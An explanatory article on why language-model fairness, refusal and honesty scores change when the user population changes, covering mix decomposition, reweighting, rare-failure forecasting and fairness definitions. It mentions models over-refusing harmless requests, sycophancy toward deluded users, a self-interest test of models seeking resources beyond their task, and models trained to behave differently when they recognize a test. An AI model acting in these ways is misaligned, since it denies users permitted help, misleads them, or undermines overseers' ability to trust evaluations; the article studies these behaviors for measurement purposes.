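# How a Language Model's Fairness, Refusal and Honesty Results Change When Its Users Change

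## What behavioral tests measure, and what can change after them

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Before release, developers and outside evaluators test how a model behaves as well as what it can do. The behavioral tests measure whether it treats different groups of users alike, which requests it declines, and whether its answers are honest. Testers send the model prompts and score the replies. The scores depend on both the model and the prompts, which someone wrote or picked with some idea of who would use the model and for what. After release, the actual users may be different people with different questions, so measured fairness, refusals and honesty can change even though the model has not.

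The *user population* is all the people, and programs acting for people, who send requests to a deployed model in a given period. The *query mix* is the share of those requests that falls into each category, such as coding or medical questions. The *test mix* is the same breakdown for the prompts in an evaluation, and it need not resemble the query mix.

### From prompts to a score

A behavioral evaluation consists of a set of prompts, the model's replies, a grader that labels each reply, and an average over the labels. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) includes a test with 35 questions from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. An AI judge sorts the model's replies into refusals and compliance, and the score is the share of refusals. Another test measures self-interest, meaning that the model takes options that would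 expand its own resources or access beyond what its task needs. It has 30 questions, each in six wordings. Because answers to the six wordings of a question tend to agree, Kaplan treats the test as 30 independent observations rather than 180.

Each part involves choices that can change the score. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (a group of nine countries and the European Union), recommends running each prompt several times, checking AI judges against human judgments on a sample, and reporting means for typical performance and worst-case figures for risk. Most safety tests use simpler scoring. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks (standardized tests for comparing models) in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) and found that 79% rely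 mainly or wholly on pass-fail shares. The international guide doesn't cover refusal testing or any other "propensity evaluations", which measure how likely a model is to respond in a certain way. Fairness and honesty tests also measure propensity, so the guide is less useful for all three than for tests of mathematical skill.

A score of 430 out of 500 describes a model's performance on those 500 questions. *Validity*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, points out that hardly anyone cares about those particular questions; people report the score because they expect it to hold more widely. They are often vague about how much more widely. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards institute NIST, separates *benchmark accuracy* (performance on the test's questions) from *generalized accuracy* (performance on the larger population of similar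 questions). Estimates of generalized accuracy have wider error bars, and two models can differ significantly on the test's questions without differing significantly on the larger population. Even generalized accuracy covers only questions similar to those in the test, so error bars computed from the test don't apply if new users ask dissimilar questions.

Critics have complained about this for some time. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 100 publications on the weaknesses of benchmarks in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* One weakness they list is the habit of testing once, without regard to how models go on to interact with people. These complaints have had little effect on the tests. Machine-learning researchers have long studied how systems handle data unlike their training data and how harm falls unevenly on vulnerable groups, but only five of the 210 benchmarks that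 Yu and colleagues reviewed took up well-documented problems of this kind.

### Fairness, refusal and honesty as numbers

A *fairness gap* is the difference between two user groups on a stated measure. If a model declines 6% of the requests from one group and 4% of those from another, the gap in refusals is two percentage points. Evaluators have to name the measure because a model can decline both groups equally often and still give one of them more wrong answers. They usually cannot see who belongs to which group, so many write prompts that signal membership. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, for example, audited Amazon's shopping chatbot Rufus for dialect bias. In live traffic, the gap also depends on what each group asks about. A group that sends more medical questions may be refused more often for that reason alone.

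The *refusal rate* is the share of requests the model declines, whether or not it should have. *Over-refusal* is declining a harmless request. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses the term this way in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with each model. Evaluators need both figures, from separate sets of prompts, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on Kaplan's 35 harmful questions but would be useless.

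Testers have to decide how to count refusals. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came with filters that redirected some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that this happened on roughly 8% of its tasks, and it scored the older model's answers along with the rest. Another firm, Vals AI, published two sets of scores, one that included the older model's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure.

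*Honesty measures* are rates of false statements, of deceiving the user, and of *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with or flattering a user when correction is warranted. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) measures sycophancy in 20-turn conversations between ChatGPT and another language model playing a deluded or conspiracy-minded user. Research assistants read every reply, marked each instance of overt praise or sycophancy, and rated its strength from 1 to 3. The score is the sum of these ratings divided by the number of turns. ChatGPT-5 in the chat app scored nearly 1, which is equivalent to one mild instance in almost every reply or one strong instance in every third.

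This number is less reliable than a refusal rate. Across all eight behaviors that the assistants looked for, the correlation between two human graders was only 0.41. The label is also narrower than the definition above, since Kirgis and colleagues score failing to push back and reinforcing a delusion under other labels.

### What an unchanged model requires

We can attribute a changed result to the users only if we know the model stayed the same. An *unchanged model* has the same weights (the numbers it learned in training), system prompt (the operator's standing instructions, which precede every conversation), tools and filters at both measurements.

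An operator can also change a safety result without retraining the model, for example by turning down its reasoning to save money. Kaplan trained a small model on subtly harmful medical advice. With step-by-step reasoning on, its answers looked like those of a model trained on correct advice until the harmful share of the training data passed three-quarters. With reasoning off, the same weights produced steadily worse behavior as the harmful share grew. The International Network tells evaluators to record the model version, the provider, the reasoning effort, and whether safeguards were on.

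Outsiders can rarely check any of this. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists changes a provider may make to a model already in service: further training, edits to the system prompt, quantization (storing the weights at lower precision, which makes the model cheaper to run), or distillation, which trains a model on another's outputs. Outsiders see the same model name after any of these changes.

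Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, investigated how often such changes happen. An API is the interface through which other programs reach a model. They sent the single letter "x" to 189 API endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities returned for the first fragment of the reply. They flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, a little under one per endpoint per year of tracking. None were on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, and 34 involved open-weight models, where users might have expected the most stability. When they asked providers about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and xAI and Fireworks did not answer.

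The method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware, so 37 is not a count of altered models. It may also miss filters that screen only for dangerous topics, because these change refusal rates but presumably not the response to "x".

System prompts are easy to change, and a change can affect all users at once. Chauvin and colleagues describe three incidents in 2025 in which users of the X platform received a version of the chatbot Grok with a modified system prompt. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of these incidents and a bad update for the third.

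A developer can have trouble tracing the effects of its own changes. In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had become worse. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes. Anthropic had lowered the default reasoning effort, which it had explained to users in the product. It had also introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of replies. That line had passed several weeks of internal testing, but one evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3% drop. Each change affected a different part of the traffic on a different schedule. At first the company could not tell the complaints from ordinary variation in feedback, and its evaluations did not reproduce the problem.

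The case concerned coding quality, but the pattern should worry anyone who studies users, because a shift in the user population would also make results worsen for some people and not for others, at different times. Researchers can best rule out a changed model by running open weights on their own machines. Otherwise, they can repeat the old prompts and check whether the score matches the old one, allowing for the small chance differences between runs of an identical model.

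### How new users change a result

With the model fixed, users can still affect three of the evaluation's four parts: the prompts, the replies and the grades.

**New users ask different things.** Suppose nurses start using a chatbot that had mostly served students. Its refusal rate rises because it declines questions about drug doses more often than questions about algebra, even though its reply to any given question has not changed. Tests rarely include each kind of request in proportion to how common it is. Yu and colleagues object that raw refusal rates are calculated as if all categories of harm were equally frequent. They compare this with WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, in which about 5 queries in 10,000 involved self-harm and about 14 involved hate or toxicity. A test with equal numbers of each gives self-harm nearly three times its due weight relative to hate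 or toxicity. The next section shows the simple arithmetic for calculating how far such differences move an average.

**The model answers the same question differently depending on who seems to be asking.** A question about tenants' rights might get a full answer when written in standard English and a vague one when written in a regional dialect. Spelling, language or a passing mention of a job may be enough to change the answer, even if the user never states an identity. The model itself is unchanged, since its weights and instructions are the same and only the input is new. If all the test prompts came from one kind of writer, changing how much each prompt counts toward the result will not reveal the problem.

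**The same answer can be safe for one person and harmful for another.** Advice to skip breakfast does little to a healthy adult but can endanger someone who takes insulin. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Safe for Whom?* by putting health and finance questions to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People with professional experience in the two fields invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability. An AI judge scored the safety of the replies on a seven-point scale, once with no information about the user and once with a client's profile. Without a profile, the replies scored about 5, or "safe". With one, they scored 5 to 6 for clients of low vulnerability and 3, or "somewhat unsafe", for highly vulnerable clients.

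The replies were identical in both conditions, so neither a refusal rate nor a count of false statements would have differed between them. In a second study, Kempermann and colleagues added details to the prompts that users said they would be likely to disclose. This did not fully close the gap, and neither did adding the details that professionals thought most relevant. The size of the drop is somewhat uncertain, because the researchers did not validate their judge against human experts on any scale, and they say the exact values depend on the judge's instructions. The drop appeared for all three models in both fields.

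### Other reasons why tests and deployment disagree

A model's results in deployment can differ from its test results for reasons unrelated to its users, the most obvious being that the model itself has changed. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 the same 100 sensitive questions and found that the share answered directly fell from 21% to 5%. When the users change instead, the model stays the same and the prompts change.

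A model's behavior can change while its API endpoint keeps the same name. Kirgis and colleagues compared their API results for ChatGPT-5 from October 2025 with results from August for the same endpoint and the same 14 opening prompts. In August, bad behaviors such as sycophancy and escalation outnumbered good ones such as pushback by about ten to one, and in October the ratio was roughly reversed. ChatGPT-4o scored about the same on both dates, so a difference in the test procedure probably doesn't explain the change.

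The product may also differ from the interface that evaluators tested. Most evaluators use the API because it is easy to automate, while most people use an app with its own system prompt and filters. Kirgis and colleagues ran the same scenarios through both. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behavior through the API as in the app, and in the app it referred the simulated user to outside help 40 times as often. For ChatGPT-5 the difference was smaller and in the opposite direction, so no standard correction can convert API scores to app scores. The samples were small, with 14 conversations for each combination of model and interface, and the researchers had to rely on OpenAI's statement that the underlying models matched.

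Sometimes the developer creates the difference on purpose. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models had, and it addressed much of this through the system prompt of its claude.ai app. A business that uses the model through the API with its own system prompt does not automatically get that fix. Filters can also make two products out of one model. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review on the forum LessWrong, describes the pair as the same model with classifiers added to Fable. Anthropic acknowledges that those classifiers will continue to block some harmless requests, so an over-refusal rate measured on Mythos 5.1 is a poor guide to how often Fable's users will have harmless requests blocked.

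*Evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is harder to isolate. Moving from a test to real conversations both changes the users and removes the signs of a test, so either could cause a difference in results. Comparing two periods of real traffic largely avoids this problem. The research Kaplan reviews is mixed. Models can often tell a test from ordinary use, and one group trained a model to behave differently when it recognized a test. Another group found that reasoning models that remark on being tested behave much the same anyway. In Kaplan's own experiments, the questions that looked most like tests showed no less drift than the others, though Kaplan does not rule out an effect. Checking a model's reasoning for remarks about being tested does not settle the question. The International Network warns that a model may recognize a test without any sign of it in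 the text.

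## How an average changes when only the users change

A refusal rate is an average over requests, and so is a rate of false statements or sycophantic replies. To see how new users move such an average, sort the requests into types. The overall rate *R* is each type's share of the traffic (*s*) multiplied by the model's rate for that type (*r*), added up over all the types:

*R* = *s*₁*r*₁ + *s*₂*r*₂ + … + *s*ₖ*r*ₖ

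This is bookkeeping and holds exactly for any traffic that someone has sorted. If the rate for every type stays fixed, only the shares can move the total, and the change is

Δ*R* = Δ*s*₁*r*₁ + Δ*s*₂*r*₂ + … + Δ*s*ₖ*r*ₖ

A hypothetical chatbot refuses 1% of coding requests, 6% of health questions and 20% of computer-security questions. Its operator has promised to keep the overall refusal rate under 5%. At launch most users are programmers, but a year later many more people ask about their health.

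| Request type | Refusal rate | Share at launch | Points added at launch | Share later | Points added later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 1% | 70% | 0.7 | 40% | 0.4 |
| Health | 6% | 20% | 1.2 | 45% | 2.7 |
| Security | 20% | 10% | 2.0 | 15% | 3.0 |
| **All requests** | | 100% | **3.9** | 100% | **6.1** |

The chatbot's refusal rate has risen from 3.9% to 6.1%, which breaks the promise, although the chatbot is just as likely to refuse any given question as it was on launch day.

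The shrinking share of programmers contributed most to the rise in the refusal rate, even though the formula for the change gives −0.3 points for coding, +1.5 for health and +1.0 for security. The negative coding figure is misleading because shares add up to 100%, so traffic that leaves one type has to turn up in another. Comparing each type's rate with the old average of 3.9% accounts for this. The model declined coding requests less often than average, so the loss of 30 points of coding traffic raised the overall rate by about 0.9 points. Health questions added about 0.5 and security questions about 0.8, which gives the same total of 2.2 points.

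### When the rates move as well

Suppose the refusal rate for health questions also rises, from 6% to 8%. The later overall rate is then 7.0%, 3.1 points above the rate at launch. The operator would like to know how much of the increase came from the change in query mix.

Demographers had the same problem with death rates, since a town can have a high death rate simply because its residents are old. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, trace the standard solution to a 1955 paper by the sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa. It splits the difference into a mix part and a rate part:

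Δ*R* = Σ Δ*s* × (average of old and new *r*) + Σ (average of old and new *s*) × Δ*r*

For the chatbot, the mix part is 2.45 points and the rate part is 0.65 points. The calculation uses only the shares and the rates, so an operator could publish those without releasing any conversations, and outsiders could do the calculation themselves.

Averaging the old and new figures is a convention. If we calculate the effect of the mix change using the launch rates, the mix accounts for 2.2 points and the rates for 0.9; using the later rates, they account for 2.7 and 0.4. Kitagawa also had a version with a third term for the two changes acting together, which here would give 2.2 points for the mix, 0.4 for the rates and 0.5 for the combination.

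The mix mattered more in all of these, but such agreement isn't guaranteed. Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026) show in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* that the choice of reference can reverse the conclusion, and that this is not always due to small samples, a badly specified model or contrived numbers. For example, a model might at first refuse health questions more often than coding requests, then do the opposite after an update. A shift from coding requests to health questions would then raise the overall refusal rate if calculated with the old rates for each topic, but lower it if calculated with the new ones. Anyone who publishes such a split should report it using both the old and the new rates.

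Machine-learning researchers have adapted the idea to models that move from one setting to another. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) uses the example of a model trained on data from West Virginia and used in Maryland. It compares error rates in the two places on a shared distribution of inputs, which avoids guessing how the model performs on inputs that one place never produced. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) criticizes many methods of this kind for lacking confidence intervals, which matter when the new setting has few labeled results.

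The rate for one type can rise even if the model hasn't changed, because a type such as "health" covers many different questions. Suppose the chatbot declines 22% of questions about drug doses and 2% of other health questions. When a fifth of health questions concern doses, it declines 6% of health questions overall. If nurses join and raise that share to 30%, it declines 8%, which accounts for the whole rise above. If doses were a separate type, the same 2 points would have counted toward the mix. The rate part therefore combines real changes in the model, differences in how new users phrase questions, and any other differences that the categories are too coarse to capture.

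A change of users is more likely to move the average in some categories than in others. NIST compared two tasks on which a set of models averaged about 83%, word problems about simple tables and questions about logical fallacies. The models' results varied more from question to question on the table problems, but were less consistent on the fallacies when the models answered the same question repeatedly. New users would therefore be more likely to move the average by bringing different table problems than by bringing different fallacy questions.

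### The same numbers as a fairness gap

The two mixes could also come from two groups who use the chatbot at the same time. If Group A sends the launch mix and Group B sends the later mix, the model refuses 3.9% of Group A's requests and 6.1% of Group B's. The fairness gap is 2.2 percentage points, even though the model treats the same question the same way whichever group asks it.

Economists who study pay would call this gap "explained". In 1973 Ronald Oaxaca divided the wage gap between men and women into a part explained by differences in their measured characteristics and a remainder, which he read as an estimate of discrimination. By that standard the chatbot doesn't discriminate, because the groups' different questions account for the full 2.2 points.

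An explained gap can still be unfair, and here that depends on whether the refusals were right. Suppose reviewers find that all the refused coding requests were harmless, along with five of the six percentage points of refused health questions and five of the twenty points of refused security requests. Over-refusal then affects 2.2% of group A's requests and 3.4% of group B's. More than half of the gap, 1.2 points, comes from harmless requests that the model should have answered. The other 1.0 point comes from requests it was right to decline, and group B seems to have no grounds for complaint about those.

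American employment law makes a similar distinction. An employer who applies one rule to everybody can still be liable if the rule disadvantages a protected group more than others and the job does not require it. A chatbot that declines too many health questions is applying a rule of this kind. The remedy would be to reduce these unnecessary refusals for everyone. If the model declined only the 1% of health questions that it should decline, the two groups' refusal rates would be 2.9% and 3.85%. The gap would shrink by more than half, and the model would not need information about which group anyone belongs to.

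The overall gap can also miss discrimination. If the model declined group A's questions 56% more often than group B's in every category, both groups would have a refusal rate of 6.1% and the gap would be zero. An auditor needs the rates by category and by group to see this. Formal definitions of fairness, covered in the next section, differ on which of these rates should be equal across groups.

### How far the average can move

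An operator usually doesn't know next year's query mix, but can still limit how much damage a change in it could do. The calculation uses the *total variation distance* between two mixes, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the shares. It equals the fraction of traffic that has to switch type to turn one mix into the other. In the example it is (0.30 + 0.25 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.30. With fixed rates for each type,

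|Δ*R*| ≤ (total variation distance) × (highest rate − lowest rate)

The chatbot's refusal rates range from 1% for coding to 20% for security, so a shift of this size can change its overall rate by at most 0.30 × 19 = 5.7 points. That would have happened if 30% of requests had switched from coding to security, raising the overall rate from 3.9% to 9.6%. The actual change was 2.2 points because most of the new traffic went to health.

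The bound is probably more useful for working out how much the traffic can change before the average passes a limit. At launch the operator has 1.1 points of room under the 5% limit. Dividing that by the 19-point range gives 0.058, so the average stays under the limit as long as less than about 6% of the traffic changes type, whatever it changes to. An operator who has never measured the rates by type must allow for a range of 100 points, and the same 0.30 shift could then move the average by 30 points.

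All this assumes that each type's rate stays the same and that any new type's rate falls within the known range. Coarse categories make the bound look tighter than it is. For example, the rate for drug doses is 22%, which is outside the 1% to 20% range, but the 6% average for health doesn't show this.

### Reweighting an old test

If the operator knows the new query mix, it can reweight the old test results instead of running the model again. Suppose the launch test had 1,000 prompts in the launch mix, and the model refused 7 of the 700 coding prompts, 12 of the 200 health prompts and 20 of the 100 security prompts. The operator multiplies each type's refusals by the type's new share divided by its old share, which is 0.57 for coding, 2.25 for health and 1.5 for security. The 39 refusals then count as 4 + 27 + 30 = 61 out of 1,000, which gives the correct rate of 6.1%.

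Reweighting makes the average less precise, since 200 health prompts now have to stand for 45% of the traffic. Statisticians express the loss as an *effective sample size*, which is the number of prompts, drawn directly from the new mix, that would give an equally precise answer. The usual formula squares the sum of the weights and divides by the sum of their squares. Here, the effective sample size of the 1,000 old prompts is about 682. A bigger shift would reduce it further. If security questions grew to 80% of the traffic and the other two types had 10% each, it would be about 155.

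Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, warn that this formula is a loose approximation, mainly because it uses only the weights and ignores what is being measured. For refusals in the example, the true figure is nearer 570 than 682, because security questions gain weight and the model's decisions on them are the least predictable. The reweighted rate of 6.1% therefore has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 8%. The operator has good reason to worry that the chatbot exceeds the 5% limit but has not shown that it does.

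The formula can also underestimate a test's precision. It never returns more than the actual number of prompts, although Elvira and colleagues point out that a well-chosen sample can give a more precise estimate than a direct one of the same size. A test with 190 coding, 520 health and 290 security prompts would be more precise than 1,200 random requests from the later mix, because it uses fewer prompts on coding, where the answer is nearly always the same. The formula would treat this test as equivalent to only about 760 random requests. The operator needs some idea of the later mix and of the rates to design such a test.

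*Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) reweights real results from 15 language models on MMLU, a knowledge test with 14,042 questions in 57 subjects. One version counts every subject equally, one weights subjects by their number of questions, and one doubles the weight of 23 scientific and quantitative subjects. The models' scores changed, but their ranking did not. This helps a buyer who only wants the best model, but not an operator who needs the score to meet a fixed limit. Doubling some weights is also a fairly small change, so a larger one might still alter the ranking.

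Reweighting also relies on the old rates for each type, which may be out of date. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) finds that, across 19 open-source models and 12 benchmarks, recent evaluations consistently predicted near-future performance better than older ones. The older evaluations also produced larger extreme errors. Operators would benefit from adding some fresh prompts of each type before reweighting.

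### Requests the test never contained

Reweighting fails when users make a type of request that the test left out. The weight for that type would be its new share divided by zero, and the test has no results to apply it to. *Effective sample size approximations as entropy measures* (2026) states the general condition as an assumption that sampling has a positive chance of producing everything that occurs in the target distribution.

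Suppose 10% of the chatbot's new traffic is legal questions, which the test did not include, and the other 90% keeps the launch mix. The tested types add 0.9 × 3.9 = 3.5 points to the overall refusal rate. The legal questions add between 0 points, if the model answers them all, and 10, if it declines them all. The overall rate is therefore between 3.5% and 13.5%. Testing another 10,000 coding prompts would not narrow that range. The effective sample size would not reveal the problem either, because the three old types keep their relative shares, so the formula gives them equal weights and returns the full 1,000.

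A small number of the right prompts can greatly reduce uncertainty about the overall refusal rate. Drug-safety researchers use a "rule of three" for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that if none of *n* patients had the side effect, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/*n*. If the operator tries 100 typical legal questions and the model answers them all, its refusal rate on legal questions is probably below 3%. Legal questions then add at most 0.3 percentage points to the overall rate, instead of up to 10.

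### Failures too rare to appear in a test

Adding users can lead to more failures even if the new users ask the same kinds of things as the old ones. A failure that happens once in a million queries has about a 1% chance of showing up in 10,000 tests, but it should happen about 100 times in 100 million queries. By the rule of three, 10,000 tests without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 3 in 10,000, which would mean 30,000 failures in those 100 million queries. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take around 3 million tests without a failure. If only 300 of the 10,000 prompts represent some group of users, the same rule shows only that the failure rate for that group is probably below 1%.

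Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to get around this by measuring each prompt's chance of getting a harmful answer, which they call its *elicitation probability*, *p*. A language model picks its words partly at random, so a prompt that it refuses ten times in a row may still have a *p* of one in a thousand. They convert *p* to a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), and look at the highest-scoring prompts in the test.

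Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that these top scores should follow a pattern. If *S*(ψ) is the fraction of prompts that score above ψ, then among the highest scores log *S* is close to a straight line:

log *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*

Jones and colleagues fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the score of the worst prompt in a deployment of *n* queries, they set *S* to 1/*n* and solve for the score that one prompt in *n* should exceed, ψ = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*.

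To test the method, the researchers had a Claude model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, then used a small batch of prompts to forecast how bad the worst prompt in a larger batch would be. When they used 900 prompts to forecast 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true worst probability. Across all the batch sizes and the four models they tried, 72% came that close. Forecasts that are too low make a model seem safer than it is, and this happened 34% of the time, against 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores.

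A factor of ten is a wide margin of error, but a test that finds no failures gives no estimate at all. The more serious limitation is that Jones and colleagues assume the test prompts and the future prompts come from the same distribution. They say they study growth in the number of queries, not changes in the queries themselves. They hope that past usage will often represent future usage, but acknowledge that attackers adapt and that users find new applications for a model. They also relied mostly on the probability of one fixed harmful sentence or keyword, because estimating the chance of *any* harmful answer would have taken too many samples.

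*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of samples needed. Its method alters a model's internal activations to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more readily, and collects answers from that version. It then weights each answer by how much more or less likely the original model was to write it than the unsafe version. This reweights answers instead of users, under the same condition that the unsafe version must be able to produce any answer the original could. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute force, and could estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. It also worked for sycophancy and made-up facts.

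These small probabilities add up over many answers. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful questions to Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. When they took only its most likely answer to each question, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each question, the model answered 74% of the questions harmfully at least once.

Their most relevant result for a change of users is that rewording a question can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. They had another model, Grok-3, rephrase 309 of the questions 25 times each, without trying to trick the model under test. Microsoft's Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about how to spread xenophobic attitudes, but a 19% chance for one of the rewordings. Sorting requests by topic would not reveal a difference like this between two groups of users.

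Angell and colleagues then used 30% of the rewordings to predict the worst case among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But they split the rewordings at random, so versions of the same question could appear in both groups. Both groups also came from the same source, so the experiment doesn't test what would happen with new users. As a next step, they suggest estimating failure rates on a realistic model of ordinary users' prompts.

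Rare-event methods can also return an estimate of exactly zero, as theirs did for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B on a question that had a 14% chance of a harmful answer when reworded. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) propose a way to score estimators that stays finite for zero estimates and can penalize underestimates more heavily than overestimates. On small models, their own estimator often scored best when both errors counted equally, but methods that tend to overestimate did best when underestimates were penalized more.

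The forecasts can fail even when the users don't change. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the method of Jones and colleagues on real WildChat prompts labelled "toxic", and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models. In one case, which they chose to illustrate a large error, a forecast made from 250 prompts for another 2,050 was too low by a factor of about 60. They split the prompts at random there too, so both sets came from the same users.

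Part of the explanation is that the top of the distribution needn't follow a straight line. The other part is the missing-type problem again, since a kind of prompt can be too rare to appear in the test but common enough to appear in deployment, so the line describes only the other prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum argue that no forecaster who sees only common prompts can succeed when a model's scores on those prompts are little help in predicting its scores on rare ones.

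They therefore propose to retrain the model until its riskiest scores follow the line. In two artificial settings, this cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 and about 60. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version cut it by a median factor of 3.3. Retraining changes the model, so an operator who does this would have to repeat the fairness, refusal and honesty tests.

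## Which fairness guarantees survive a change of population

A developer who promises to treat two groups of users alike has to say which of the model's rates will be equal for both groups. Researchers have studied this mainly for *classifiers*, programs that sort cases into two classes, such as loan applicants who will default and those who will repay. The classifier flags some cases as positive, and the true class of each case becomes known later. In the three common definitions of fairness below, *A* is a person's group, *Y* = 1 means the case is truly positive, and *Ŷ* = 1 means the classifier flagged it.

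- *Demographic parity* means that the classifier flags the same share of each group: P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = *a*) = P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = *b*).
- *Equalized odds* means that it flags the same share of each group's truly positive cases, and also the same share of each group's truly negative cases: P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = *y*, *A* = *a*) = P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = *y*, *A* = *b*), for both *y* = 0 and *y* = 1.
- *Predictive parity* means that a flag is correct equally often in each group: P(*Y* = 1 | *Ŷ* = 1, *A* = *a*) = P(*Y* = 1 | *Ŷ* = 1, *A* = *b*).

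A classifier can satisfy demographic parity by flagging members of one group at random, as Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments*. Equalized odds rules this out, but it assumes the recorded labels are unbiased.

### When only the base rate changes

A group's *base rate*, π, is the share of its cases that are truly positive. Suppose a classifier flags 80% of a group's positive cases (its true-positive rate, *T*) and 10% of the negative ones (its false-positive rate, *F*). The share of the whole group that it flags is

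π*T* + (1 − π)*F* = *F* + π(*T* − *F*)

At a base rate of 0.3, the classifier flags 0.24 + 0.07 = 31% of the group. Suppose the base rate rises to 0.5, but the positive cases still look like the old positive cases and the negative cases like the old negative ones. The true positive rate *T* and false positive rate *F* don't change, but the classifier now flags 0.40 + 0.05 = 45% of the group. Each percentage point added to the base rate raises the flagged share by *T* − *F*, or 0.7 points. This difference is larger for classifiers that separate the two classes better, so they lose demographic parity faster as the base rate changes.

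*Precision*, the share of flags that are correct, is π*T* divided by the share of cases flagged. It rises from 0.24/0.31 = 77% to 0.40/0.45 = 89% as π rises from 0.3 to 0.5. The odds that a flag is correct equal the odds of a positive case times *T*/*F*, which is 8 here. When the odds of a positive case rise from 3:7 to 1:1, the odds that a flag is correct therefore rise from 24:7 to 8:1.

To apply this to a chatbot, read "flagged" as refused and "positive" as truly harmful.

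| Classifier's rate | Meaning for refusals | Base rate 30% | Base rate 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate | Harmful requests refused | 80% | 80% |
| False-positive rate | Harmless requests refused | 10% | 10% |
| Share flagged | Refusal rate | 31% | 45% |
| Precision | Refusals that were justified | 77% | 89% |

Harmful requests are much rarer than this in real traffic, which makes precision even more sensitive to how common they are. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and 2% of harmless ones, whoever sends them. If 1% of group A's requests are harmful and 3% of group B's, it refuses 2.9% of A's requests and 4.6% of B's. Of its refusals, 31% are justified for group A and 58% for group B. Equalized odds holds exactly, but demographic parity is off by 1.8 points and predictive parity by 27. Equalized odds seems the most sensible of the three for refusals, because a user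 with a harmless question has the same 2% chance of being refused in either group.

Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, prove the general result that a classifier that satisfies equalized odds in the old population also satisfies it in the new one, under the key assumption that P(*X* | *Y*, *A*) is the same in both. Here *X* is everything the classifier sees about a case. Base rates may change by different amounts in different groups, and the groups may grow or shrink. The result holds because the classifier decides from *X* and *A* alone, so if a group's positive and negative cases each look the same as before, it flags the same share of each. Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022) had already noted this in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*.

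The newer paper adds that a useful classifier generally cannot satisfy demographic parity at two different sets of base rates. The exception is when the changes happen to offset each other:

Δπₐ(*T*ₐ − *F*ₐ) = Δπ_b(*T*_b − *F*_b)

Suppose group A has the rates above and a base rate of 0.3, so the classifier flags 31% of it. Group B's base rate is 0.5, and the operator has set a stricter threshold for it, with *T* = 0.56 and *F* = 0.06, which also flags 31%. If group A's base rate rises by 10 points, group B's must rise by exactly 14 points for parity to hold, with 38% of each group flagged. Changing both base rates by the same proportion does not generally preserve parity, although a remark in the paper suggests that it does. For example, raising both by a fifth leads the classifier to flag 35.2% of group A and 36.0% of group B. By the odds formula, predictive parity survives a change in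 base rates if and only if the odds of a positive case change by the same factor in both groups.

In Asiaee and Aryan's experiments on synthetic data, the equalized odds gap stayed near 0.03 however far the base rates moved, while the demographic parity gap grew from almost zero to over 0.2. Because they generated the data to satisfy their assumption, the results confirm the algebra but aren't evidence of whether real populations change this way.

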